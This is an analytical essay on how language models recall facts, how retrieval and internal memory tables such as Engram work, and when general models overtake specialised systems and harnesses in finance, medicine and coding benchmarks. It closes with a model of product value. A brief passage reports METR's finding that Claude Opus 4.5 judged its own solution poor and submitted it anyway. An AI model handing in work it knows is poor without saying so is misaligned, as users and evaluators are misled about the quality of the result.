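Models also do worse on rare facts in older tests. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model that answered 49% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, but only 19% of those in PopQA, which includes many obscure people, places and works.

DeepSeek's models show how much this depends on size. The figures in the table come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which compares three models before post-training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, and MultiLoKo tests local knowledge in many languages. The size listed for V4.1 Flash excludes a separate memory, described below.

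| Model | Total parameters | MMLU-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | MultiLoKo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | 284 billion | 68.3% | 30.1% | 42.6% |
| V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 74.1% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 73.5% | 55.2% | 50.9% |

V4.1 Flash is a third the size of V4 Pro. It scores slightly higher on the exam but 13 points lower on SimpleQA Verified. This fits Li's finding that models of a given size have improved at reasoning but not at recall.

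Progress in other languages looks slower. From V4 Flash to V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek gained 12 points on SimpleQA Verified, which is in English, but only 3 on the multilingual MultiLoKo. This is weak evidence because the two tests differ in difficulty. AA-Omniscience can't measure progress in other languages because all its questions are in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. A score of 68% may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model knows Indonesian land law.

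Unaided recall is almost useless for events after training ends, because the model's parameters no longer change. The model can be right about last week only if nothing has changed since training or it makes a lucky guess. The tests mostly leave out such events. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions were first answerable in 2025, the year of the test. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a recall test that accepts only facts that never change or that have a date in the question. Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that a model knows what has happened since its training text was collected.

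### How the three readings of "comprehensive" fare

The exposure reading is nearly true, but only if we define the relevant text narrowly. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens, about 39 trillion of them from text-only documents. By Villalobos and colleagues' estimates, those 39 trillion tokens equal between 19% and 77% of the distinct, usable text on the public web. The share is lower if DeepSeek's total includes repeated text. The estimates also exclude most books, paywalled journals and private records.

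No current model comes close to recalling most recorded facts. The best models score above 50% on both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, but neither test is a random sample from a large catalogue. Such a sample would look more like the hardest tier of Li's test, where even the best models fail on most questions.

The expert reading is the most likely to be true. People with PhDs in the relevant field score 65% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, according to Artificial Analysis, and the leading models passed that score some time ago. However, these are exam questions that include all the necessary information. A specialist at work also has to find out what the problem is, and usually has documents to consult.

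### How retrieval works

Retrieval also gives the model documents to consult. Suppose someone asks when a village bridge opened. The model decides whether to search, and if so writes a query, such as the bridge's name and "opened". A search system compares the query with an index of pages. It may look for pages containing the same words. Or it may convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose lists are most similar to the query's, which also finds pages that use different words. The software running the model then adds the best passages to the model's input. The model reads them and either answers or searches again.

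None of this changes the parameters. If another user asks about the bridge a minute later, the model has to look it up again.

Looking things up can replace many parameters. In 2022 Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, a model that retrieved text from a database of 2 trillion tokens as it made predictions. It performed about as well as GPT-3 with one twenty-fifth of the parameters. The following year Mallen and colleagues introduced the PopQA benchmark and found that increasing model size mainly improved answers about popular subjects. Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects, while models without it remained competitive on popular ones.

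Haas and colleagues report that recent models also do much better with tools, getting nearly every question on SimpleQA Verified right, compared with 56% at best without them. For short questions about published facts, search makes up for almost everything a model can't recall.

That result makes search look better than it is, though, because of how the questions were chosen. Every question in the original SimpleQA came with at least two web pages that supported the answer. Haas and colleagues then used search-equipped models to look for conflicting sources and dropped the questions they couldn't resolve. The remaining questions all have good answers that are known to be online.

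### Where retrieval fails

The questions that Haas and colleagues dropped give some idea of how often things go wrong elsewhere. They removed about 800 questions, 30% of those left at that stage, because publishers of the supporting pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. A model might find some of those facts on other pages, but SimpleQA covers niche facts that may appear on only a few.

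An accessible web page can still be wrong. Haas and colleagues compared sources for the 1,218 simple questions left after earlier filtering, each of which was supposed to have one answer. They discarded 145 of them (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed too much. A model that reads only the top search result would miss such disagreements.

Sometimes the right page exists but the search doesn't find it, for instance because the bridge has a local name that the user doesn't know. The model may also fail to search. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is poor at judging what it knows calls tools unnecessarily and fails to call them when it should. A high hallucination rate is therefore a problem even for a model with a search engine.

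Finally, the model can misread what it finds. Mr Branding (2025), a blog, cites a finding by the European Broadcasting Union that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of test cases, whatever the language. News is harder to report correctly than a founding date because an answer has to summarise several statements and attribute them to the right people. The finding is from 2025, so newer models may do better.

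Small error rates compound across the steps of looking something up. If a system has a 95% chance of success at each of four steps (deciding correctly to search, finding a suitable page, getting accurate information from it and reading it correctly), and the errors are independent, it succeeds 81% of the time. It can do better by checking several pages, but that requires more reading.

### Stores of facts inside the model

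Another approach keeps the facts inside the model but moves some of them into a separate part that needs little computation to use. Meta's memory layers are one version. Each layer contains a large table of stored entries, each with a list of numbers as its key. The model compares its current state with the keys and uses only the few entries that match best, so the table can grow a great deal while the arithmetic per token hardly changes. Berges and colleagues, who developed memory layers further, reported especially large gains on factual questions.

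DeepSeek's version, Engram, finds its entries from the text alone. When the model has just read "Princess of Wales", Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters. It then uses eight fixed formulas to turn each sequence into row numbers in a large table. Different phrases can end up on the same row, but using eight formulas makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows.

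The rows contain numbers that the model learned in training. Before using them, it checks whether they suit the context by calculating a weight between 0 and 1:

α = σ(h · k / √d)

h is a list of d numbers representing the text so far, and k is a list of the same length calculated from the retrieved rows. Both are first scaled to a standard size. As in the scoring of experts, the product is large when the lists match, and σ converts it into α, a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the retrieved information by α and adds it to its own calculation, so a row that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

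The facts in Engram's table are still parametric knowledge and date from training. Engram is not retrieval in the sense used above, because nobody can open the table and read a sentence about Princess Diana or correct a date in it. Its advantage is that the table can sit in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on an AI chip. The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows in advance. When Cheng and colleagues added a 100-billion-parameter table in this way, the model generated text at most 2.8% more slowly.

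To measure the benefit, they trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same text. One was an ordinary mixture of experts. In the other, a 5.7 billion-parameter Engram table replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts in each layer. A third model had a larger table of 18.5 billion parameters.

| Test | Mixture of experts | With Engram, same total size | With larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
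| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| PopQA (less famous subjects) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| MMLU (exam) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

At the same total size, the table barely improved recall of obscure facts but improved reasoning more. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary model uses its first several layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is one person. A model with Engram can look the phrase up, which leaves more layers for harder work. The internal state at the fifth layer of their Engram model was most similar to the state at about the twelfth layer of the ordinary one.

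Cheng and colleagues also switched off the table in a trained model. Without it, the model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. They conclude that the table is the main store of factual knowledge. But the model had learned to rely on the table, so switching it off may have disrupted more than the recall of facts. And since the ordinary model, which has no table, recalled nearly as much, its experts must have stored most of the same facts.

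DeepSeek gave V4.1 Flash an Engram memory of 196 billion parameters in addition to its main network of 552 billion. The memory holds about 27% of the parameters that are idle for any one token, slightly above the 20% to 25% that worked best in Cheng and colleagues' smaller trials. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a similar memory in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the design has spread beyond DeepSeek.

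DeepSeek's published comparison doesn't isolate what the memory contributes to V4.1 Flash, but it can be roughly estimated. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters without the memory and 748 billion with it. If recall rises with the logarithm of size, as in Li's test, a line through the scores of V4 Flash and V4 Pro predicts about 40% on SimpleQA Verified for the smaller size and 44% for the larger. V4.1 Flash scored 42.3%. Its memory thus seems to hold facts no better than ordinary parameters do, although the newer model also had more and better training text. Engram doesn't appear to make a large store of facts much smaller, though it does make it cheaper to run.

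### A small model that looks everything up

If search works so well, a model may not need to store many facts. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has argued that companies are racing to build a "cognitive core". In a post quoted in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*, he describes it as a model of a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would reason well, use tools and look up nearly everything else.

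Such a model could run on a phone. The software engineer Sean Goedecke imagines one that works all day at almost no cost, researching topics and summarising notifications. He argues that giving it a short summary from a search is several orders of magnitude cheaper than relying on a model that already knows the facts.

The saving in arithmetic per answer is smaller than that. A 3 billion-parameter model that reads a 50-token question and a 300-token summary does about 2 × 10¹² operations. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, does about 10¹³ to answer the same question without looking anything up, which is only five times as much. If the small model has to read ten full web pages instead of a summary, it does ten times as much arithmetic as K3. Its main advantage is that it needs little enough memory to fit on a phone, unlike K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters in total.

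The main objection, which Goedecke also raises, is that good reasoning may require a lot of background knowledge. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has to understand the terms and acronyms in a question before it can search efficiently. A doctor who has never heard of a disease won't search for it by name, and may not notice that a page about it is twenty years out of date.

An experiment with people supports the objection. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% even with access to the web, compared with 65% for experts. The non-experts could reason and search, but they didn't know the field well enough to choose what to search for or to use what they found. GPQA deliberately uses questions that are hard to look up, so the gap would be smaller for everyday questions. A model can also read far more pages than a person in the same time.

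The evidence from models is mixed. Cheng and colleagues' test supports Karpathy's view, because with the table switched off, the model lost most of its recall but could still understand a text. This suggests that reading depends much less on the store of facts than recall does. However, the remaining network had over 20 billion parameters and had trained on the same text, so it still held a lot of knowledge.

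DeepSeek tested V4.1 Flash as an agent with tools, which makes it a more practical comparison. The company reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, such as those in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model works through a computer's command line. Tools evidently didn't make up for everything the smaller model lacked, though the larger models may also reason better.

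The small model in Karpathy's proposal would have to identify the questions it can't answer, which developers can train it to do. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the original AA-Omniscience questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku may suit tool use, because they can pass a question to a search engine instead of guessing. Such a model can look up the year a bridge opened, but it will have more trouble when an answer depends on twenty facts that it hasn't identified as relevant.

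## What stronger general models did to specialised systems

The idea that stronger general models make specialised work worthless is older than chatbots. Its usual source is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have ended up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge of the problem.

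His explanation starts from the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computing power they have now. If computing power is fixed, adding expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, so they add it, and the system gets better. But far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The built-in knowledge then makes the system more complicated and less able to use the extra power.

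Sutton gives four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers were trying to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn from data replaced programs that searched for edges and simple shapes.

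These examples all have a clear goal, such as winning at Go or transcribing a sentence correctly. A program that drafts replies to insurance claims also has to get access to the firm's files and satisfy its lawyers, and more computing power does neither. Sutton also accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". That help matters little to a scientist who wants a lasting result, but a company can make money from it.

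The essay is also an awkward source to cite for a forecast about stored knowledge, because Sutton wants AI systems that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that merely contain what people have discovered.

### From research to start-ups

Sam Altman gave founders a similar warning in April 2024 on the podcast 20VC (2024). He said a start-up building on AI can either assume that models won't improve and build small additions to make up for their weaknesses, or assume that models will keep improving at the same pace. He told start-ups that took the first approach, "We're going to steamroll you." He thought 95% of the world should bet on improvement, but that many start-ups had bet against it.

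The Decoder reports his example that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, it would overtake any company whose product depended only on GPT-4. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, suggested judging a start-up by how it reacts to the prospect of a model 100 times better. Companies that keep asking to try the next model first are probably on the right track.

People often repeat the warning more broadly. A start-up founder writing in Fortune (2024) summarised it as a threat to any product in or around OpenAI's "blast radius". In the transcript, Altman warns only companies that bet against models improving. He also stood to gain from the advice, since start-ups that plan around the next model are likely to buy it from OpenAI.

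Petersson's essay *AI founders will learn the bitter lesson* (January 2025) applied Sutton's argument to start-ups. The investor Sumeet Singh did the same in *Two Ways to Win in the Post-software Era* (December 2025). Singh writes that most AI founders build specialist tools the way they would have built subscription software a decade ago, and calls this a trap.

A reader of Petersson's essay replied that the main problem for most AI start-ups is getting context, such as information about a new drug from a pharmaceutical company's internal systems, and that this usually has more to do with people than technology. Sutton's argument is much stronger against software that makes up for a weakness in the model than against software that supplies missing information.

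### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, the financial data company, built its own language model and described it in *BloombergGPT* (2023), published the same month GPT-4 was released. The model has 50.6 billion parameters, and about half of its training text was financial.

This specialisation limited how far Bloomberg could scale the training. The Chinchilla results suggested about 1.1 trillion tokens for its compute budget, but Bloomberg had only about 700 billion. It could have added more general text, but it had no more financial text and didn't want the financial share to fall below half. It trained on 569 billion tokens and stopped because the model was no longer getting better at predicting text outside its training data.

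The run took 512 chips about 53 days, or roughly 650,000 chip-hours. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million.

In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), from Queen's University in Canada and the bank JPMorgan, compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT a few months later. They ran GPT-4 themselves and took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. The "older general model" in the table is the best of three that Bloomberg used for comparison, and the last column gives the best small model trained for each task.

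| Task | Older general model | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 50 | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 53 | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 79 | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about financial reports | 36 | 43 | 76 | 61 |

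The last row shows the percentage of correct answers. The other rows show a score out of 100 that penalises both missed items and false ones.

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, though OpenAI hasn't announced any special financial training for it. Specialised text did help at a given scale. BloombergGPT did better than the older general models on most tasks, although the largest of them, BLOOM, had taken more than twice as much compute to train. But a much larger scale helped more, as Sutton would have predicted. GPT-4 took about 90 times as much compute as BloombergGPT, by Epoch AI's estimate.

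The small models, however, beat GPT-4 by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names. The best model on names used a statistical method much older than large language models. It scored 83 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17 after training on general text. In 2023, a company with one narrow task and plenty of matching examples could therefore still do better with a small model of its own. GPT-4 also did much worse than financial professionals, who answered 89% of the questions about reports correctly. Newer general models may have closed both gaps.

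Stronger general models threatened Bloomberg's business less than they threatened BloombergGPT. Bloomberg's customers pay largely for its data, and it could use another company's model in its products without giving up that data. According to *FinGPT*, one use of BloombergGPT was to turn ordinary requests into Bloomberg's own query language, which is useful only with access to Bloomberg's data.

### Medprompt and o1-preview

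In medicine, a general model first overtook the specialists with the help of an elaborate harness. A newer general model then overtook the harness.

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a harness that Microsoft researchers built around GPT-4. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist system, without any additional medical training.

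Medprompt searches a collection of practice questions for those most similar to the exam question. It puts them in the prompt as examples, each with a step-by-step explanation that GPT-4 wrote in advance. The researchers discarded explanations that led to wrong answers. GPT-4 then reasons through the exam question step by step. Medprompt repeats the process several times, shuffling the answer options because models slightly favour some positions, and takes a majority vote.

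A year later, some of the same researchers tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) gave it the questions with only a simple prompt. One co-author worked at OpenAI.

| System | MedQA | Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo with five examples | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 84.4% | 92.7% |
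| GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| o1-preview, simple prompt | 96.0% | 98.2% |

With a simple prompt, o1-preview made fewer than half as many errors on MedQA as GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The Japanese exam makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, because it was held after o1-preview's training data ended. Medprompt still scored higher on one part of the MMLU exam, clinical knowledge, by 95.8% to 93.6%.

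The team then tried parts of Medprompt on o1-preview and found that only some still helped. Adding example questions reduced its score on MedQA and was neutral or harmful on most other tests. Asking it to reason step by step was unnecessary because OpenAI had trained it to do that. But taking a majority vote over several attempts improved the results on every test, because a vote cancels out some of the random errors that even a better model makes.

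Voting is expensive, though. For all 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o with a few examples cost about $5 and scored 88%. GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and scored 92%, and o1-preview with five votes cost about $500 and scored 96%. Each four-point gain multiplied the cost by about ten, so a company with a tight budget still had a reason to use Medprompt with the cheaper model. The original combination of Medprompt and GPT-4 Turbo was both less accurate and more expensive than o1-preview.

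### Coding harnesses on SWE-bench

Researchers have tested more harnesses in programming than in medicine. Many used SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code and has to write a fix. The fix must pass both the tests that failed until the original programmers fixed the problem and the tests that already passed before then.

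In 2024, the harness made a large difference. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench. When a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote a fix in one go, it solved 2.7%. When it could type commands into an ordinary Linux command line and see the results, it solved 11%. With SWE-agent, a harness designed for language models, it solved 18%.

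SWE-agent gives the model a small set of simple commands. It shows at most 100 lines of a file at a time and prompts the model to narrow any search that returns more than 50 results. When the model edits a file, the harness checks the new code for basic errors and rejects the edit if it finds any. It also shortens each old output to one line, so the model doesn't have to reread everything it has seen.

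Yang and colleagues tested these features by changing them one at a time. Without the editing command, the score fell from 18% to 10.3%. Showing whole files reduced it to 12.7%. A search tool modelled on human code editors, which shows matches one by one, gave 12%, less than the 15.7% without any special search tool. The model tended to look through every match until it used up its budget or context window. Specialised engineering can therefore lower performance if it doesn't suit the model.

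Other harnesses did better still. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) notes that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the harness. OpenAI also released SWE-bench Verified, 500 problems that human programmers had checked for fairness. The newer GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them with the best open-source harness, Agentless. As *SWE-MILE* (2026) explains, Agentless takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, repairing it and checking the repair, rather than letting the model decide what to do next.

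The SWE-agent team then built *mini-swe-agent* to see whether a harness a hundredth of the size could work nearly as well. It has about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line. In July 2025 it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, according to SWE-bench's list of milestones. The benchmark's team now uses it to compare models on equal terms.

| Date | Model | Harness | SWE-bench Verified |
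|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| July 2025 | not stated | mini-SWE-agent | 65% |
| early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 76.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.0% |

The third figure comes from the software developer Simon Willison and the last from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. With almost no harness, a 2026 model solved nearly three times as many problems as GPT-4o had two years earlier with the best harness OpenAI tried. A start-up that had spent those two years perfecting a harness for GPT-4o would have needed the new model to keep up.

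Some of the gain from 33% to 97% may come from memorisation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen its problems or solutions in training. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page rates it "Flawed". The scores also do not show whether Claude Opus 5 would do better with a more elaborate harness, since at 97% it has almost no room to improve.

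### The same model in different harnesses

To find out whether harnesses still matter, researchers have to run the same model in several of them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, did this in February 2026. It usually estimates the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Critics had suggested that METR underestimated the models by using its own simple harnesses instead of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

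METR (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex had a clear advantage over the harness it was compared with. To allow for chance, METR drew thousands of random resamples of its results and counted how often each harness came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop of acting and reading the result in 50.7% of resamples. With GPT-5, Codex beat a more complicated METR harness, which generates several possible actions and picks the best, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

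Some of the failures came from using the tools without a person present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work, when there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Programmers normally check on these tools as they work, so METR's result is weak evidence of how much the tools help them. METR also thinks that minor changes to its setup could have improved the results moderately.

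Other comparisons from 2026 favour the model makers' tools. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* used a harder successor to SWE-bench, and Terminal-Bench keeps a leaderboard for its command-line tasks. Both include results from Terminus 2, a simple harness that is neutral between model makers.

| Model | Benchmark | Terminus 2 | Maker's own tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
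| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-Bench Pro | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-Bench Pro | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 78.2% | 83.4% | 5.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 74.6% | 78.9% | 4.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 80.4% | 83.1% | 2.7 points |

The Terminal-Bench scores have margins of error of ±2.0 to ±2.5 points, so the smallest gap could easily be chance, but all six differences are in the same direction. The smaller GPT-5.4 models gained most. The nano version in Codex scored slightly higher than the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus 2, so a good harness made up for a much weaker model.

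Older models may also need more help from their harnesses. The Center for AI Safety found a gap of 25 points for GPT-5 and 4 for GPT-5.4. That fits the idea that better models can work with simpler harnesses, though two models from one company are weak evidence. The 25-point gap is also hard to reconcile with METR's finding that Codex gave GPT-5 no advantage, although the tasks were different and METR compared Codex with a more complicated harness than Terminus 2.

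The advantage may not come from better design alone. METR points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised these tools for their own models. A maker can also train its models to use its tool, which an outside developer can't do with a closed model. Yet a maker's setup doesn't always get the higher score. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus 2, three points more than Anthropic had reported.

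Independent companies can still improve on a plain model. A chart that Quesma (2026) published in April shows Blitzy, a specialised coding system, at 66.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the best result listed for a model alone was 57.7%. Quesma checked Blitzy's score, but the other companies reported their own. The chart doesn't give costs, and a company can raise its score by paying for more attempts, a method Medprompt's voting also relied on.

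For the leading models of 2026, the evidence on coding suggests that scores differ by about three to five points between harnesses, and a new generation of models usually brings a larger gain. Epoch AI concluded, in an article on the skills that SWE-bench Verified tests, that the harness determines performance as much as the model does, which fairly describes GPT-4's results in 2024.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

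The largest recent harness effect was not in coding but on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness on the same day.

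The second harness used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Context management determines which parts of a long record of actions and results the model sees, and in what form. SWE-agent did a basic version of this by shortening old output to one line. A model that has to work out an environment's rules by trial and error can easily waste moves if it loses track of what it has learned, which could explain why the choice of harness mattered so much more here than in METR's tests.

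The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare the model with others, because every model gets the same standard harness. The 99.9% score is more relevant to someone who wants the task done. The surrounding software removed nearly all of the remaining errors, so the harness was still useful even with a very strong model.

But the software came from the company that made the model, which is awkward for a start-up whose main product is a better way of managing context. The model maker can build the same thing, adapt it to the next model before release and include it in the price, so the start-up's work may be valuable and still make no money.

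### Losing customers and losing supply

Benchmarks show which system performs better, but a company with the weaker system can still keep its customers, as Bloomberg's position suggests. The fall in software shares in early 2026 doesn't show that customers left either, because a share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn for years to come. It can fall long before any customers leave, or even if none do.

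A company can also lose its market to a product that isn't better. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that the smartwatch maker Pebble lost because Apple controlled the platform, not because Apple's watch had better features. Apple rejected the iPhone version of f.lux, an app that reduces blue light in the evening, because it used functions reserved for Apple. Apple later built a similar feature, Night Shift, into the phone. According to the article, Google and Microsoft displaced many companies by offering a workable alternative, steadily improving it and keeping control of the platform.

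AI applications have a similar problem when their supplier is also a competitor. A coding tool that runs on Claude or GPT competes with Claude Code or Codex while paying Anthropic or OpenAI for the model. The supplier can raise the price, release new models to its own tool first, or stop selling to the competitor.

Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, is the clearest case so far. It grew quickly using other companies' models, then began training its own. Its early reliance on outside models was consistent with Altman's advice, because each better model it could buy made the editor more useful.

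Then SpaceX bought Cursor. SpaceX also owns SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok and a direct competitor of OpenAI. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

OpenAI made its decision after Cursor changed owners, and the decision did not depend on a new model that could do Cursor's job without the editor. Neither better engineering nor a correct forecast of how fast models would improve could have prevented it. Cursor can fall back on its own models and its new owner's, but programmers who preferred OpenAI's models would have a reason to switch editors. A smaller company with no model of its own would have to find another supplier whose model was nearly as good, and that supplier might well sell a competing product too.

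## Deciding what to build when a stronger model is expected

A company that expects a much stronger general model next year has to decide whether to build its product now, build it later or drop it. Scientists who run long computations face a similar decision, since faster computers will soon be available than any they buy now. In 1999, astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it is better to wait.

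### When waiting gets a computation done sooner

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assume that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. A team has a fixed budget, buys one computer and keeps it until the job ends. If the job would take N months on today's computer, and the team waits w months before buying, the job ends after

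T = w + N × 2^(−w/18)

months. The first term is the wait, and the second is the running time on the faster computer.

At the start, each month of waiting cuts the running time by a fraction ln 2/18, or about 3.85%. Waiting therefore gets the job done sooner if 3.85% of the running time is more than a month, which is true of any job longer than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. (The slope of T at w = 0 is 1 − N ln 2/18, which is negative when N is above that value.) A shorter job finishes soonest if the team starts it at once.

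For a job that would take N months if started now, where N is more than 26, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months. The job then takes 26 months to run, whatever its original length. A team with a 41-month job that waits a year will finish 38 months from now, just over three months earlier than if it had started immediately. The gain is larger for a ten-year job, which ends in about five and a half years if the team first waits 40 months.

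The paper is partly a joke (it suggests spending the wait at the beach), but its arithmetic is sound and depends on the 18-month doubling known as Moore's law. *Simulations* (2012) uses the same growth rate to calculate how much waiting shortens a computation, and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will eventually fail.

In AI training, both chips and methods improve. If the rates cited earlier hold, each year computing power per dollar rises by 49% and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5, so a fixed budget goes 3.7 times further. The threshold then falls from 26 months to about nine, which matches Epoch AI's view that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

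### Why a product is different

A computation is worth nothing until it ends, so only the finishing date matters, whereas a product earns money every month it is on sale. A company that waits loses that income. It also loses what it would have learned from customers and their corrections to the product's mistakes, which are useful for testing the next version.

A product's builder can also replace the model inside it, whereas Gottbrath and colleagues' team has to keep its computer. Even a machine that nobody can upgrade may be worth building early if people can use it before a faster one is available. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer for studying the vibrations of stars. Shortly after the builders finished it, processor speeds quadrupled and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it, but the old machine had already made their method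 feasible.

The original calculation still applies to the building work, because better coding models make programming faster. If a product takes six months to build, waiting would bring the launch forward only if building speed doubled more often than about every four months. Few companies can count on that, since much of the six months goes on meetings, approvals and getting access to other people's systems.

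### What a project is worth if a model may overtake it

Suppose a product costs c and takes b months to build. It then earns v a month, net of running costs, until month H, when the company would replace it anyway. A general model that matches the product arrives at a constant rate of h a month, so the chance that it has not arrived by month t is e^(−ht), and the average time until it arrives is 1/h months. Once it arrives, the product earns only a share s of v, because customers leave or pay less.

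The expected yield in month t is therefore v[s + (1 − s)e^(−ht)]. Adding this up from month b to month H and subtracting the cost gives the project's value:

Value = v[s(H − b) + (1 − s)(e^(−hb) − e^(−hH))/h] − c

In this invented example, a project costs $100,000 (c = 100), takes six months to build (b = 6) and then yields $10,000 a month (v = 10) until month 36 (H = 36). Both c and v are in thousands of dollars. If no model ever matched the product, it would earn $300,000, or $200,000 after costs. The table shows the project's value when a matching model may arrive.

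| Average time until a matching model arrives | Nothing survives (s = 0) | A quarter survives (s = 0.25) | Half survives (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −78 | −9 | +61 |
| 12 months | −33 | +25 | +83 |
| 24 months | +33 | +75 | +117 |
| 36 months | +72 | +104 | +136 |

If the stronger model takes an average of 12 months to arrive, the project loses money if the model wipes out its income, but breaks even if 14% of that income survives. If none survives, the project needs an average wait of about 17 months to break even. If at least a third survives, the project won't lose money on average however soon the model arrives, because a third of 300 covers the cost. The company can then decide whether to build without forecasting the arrival date.

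The formula assumes the company spends the whole 100 even if the model arrives halfway through the build. If the average wait for the model is 12 months, the chance that it arrives before the product is ready is 39%. If the company spreads its spending evenly over the six months and stops when the model appears, the expected loss with s = 0 falls from 33 to 12.

Building something smaller first helps even more. Under the same assumptions, a first version that takes two months to build, costs 33 and earns 5 a month gains about 15. It earns half as much each month, but it is on sale for longer before the stronger model arrives.

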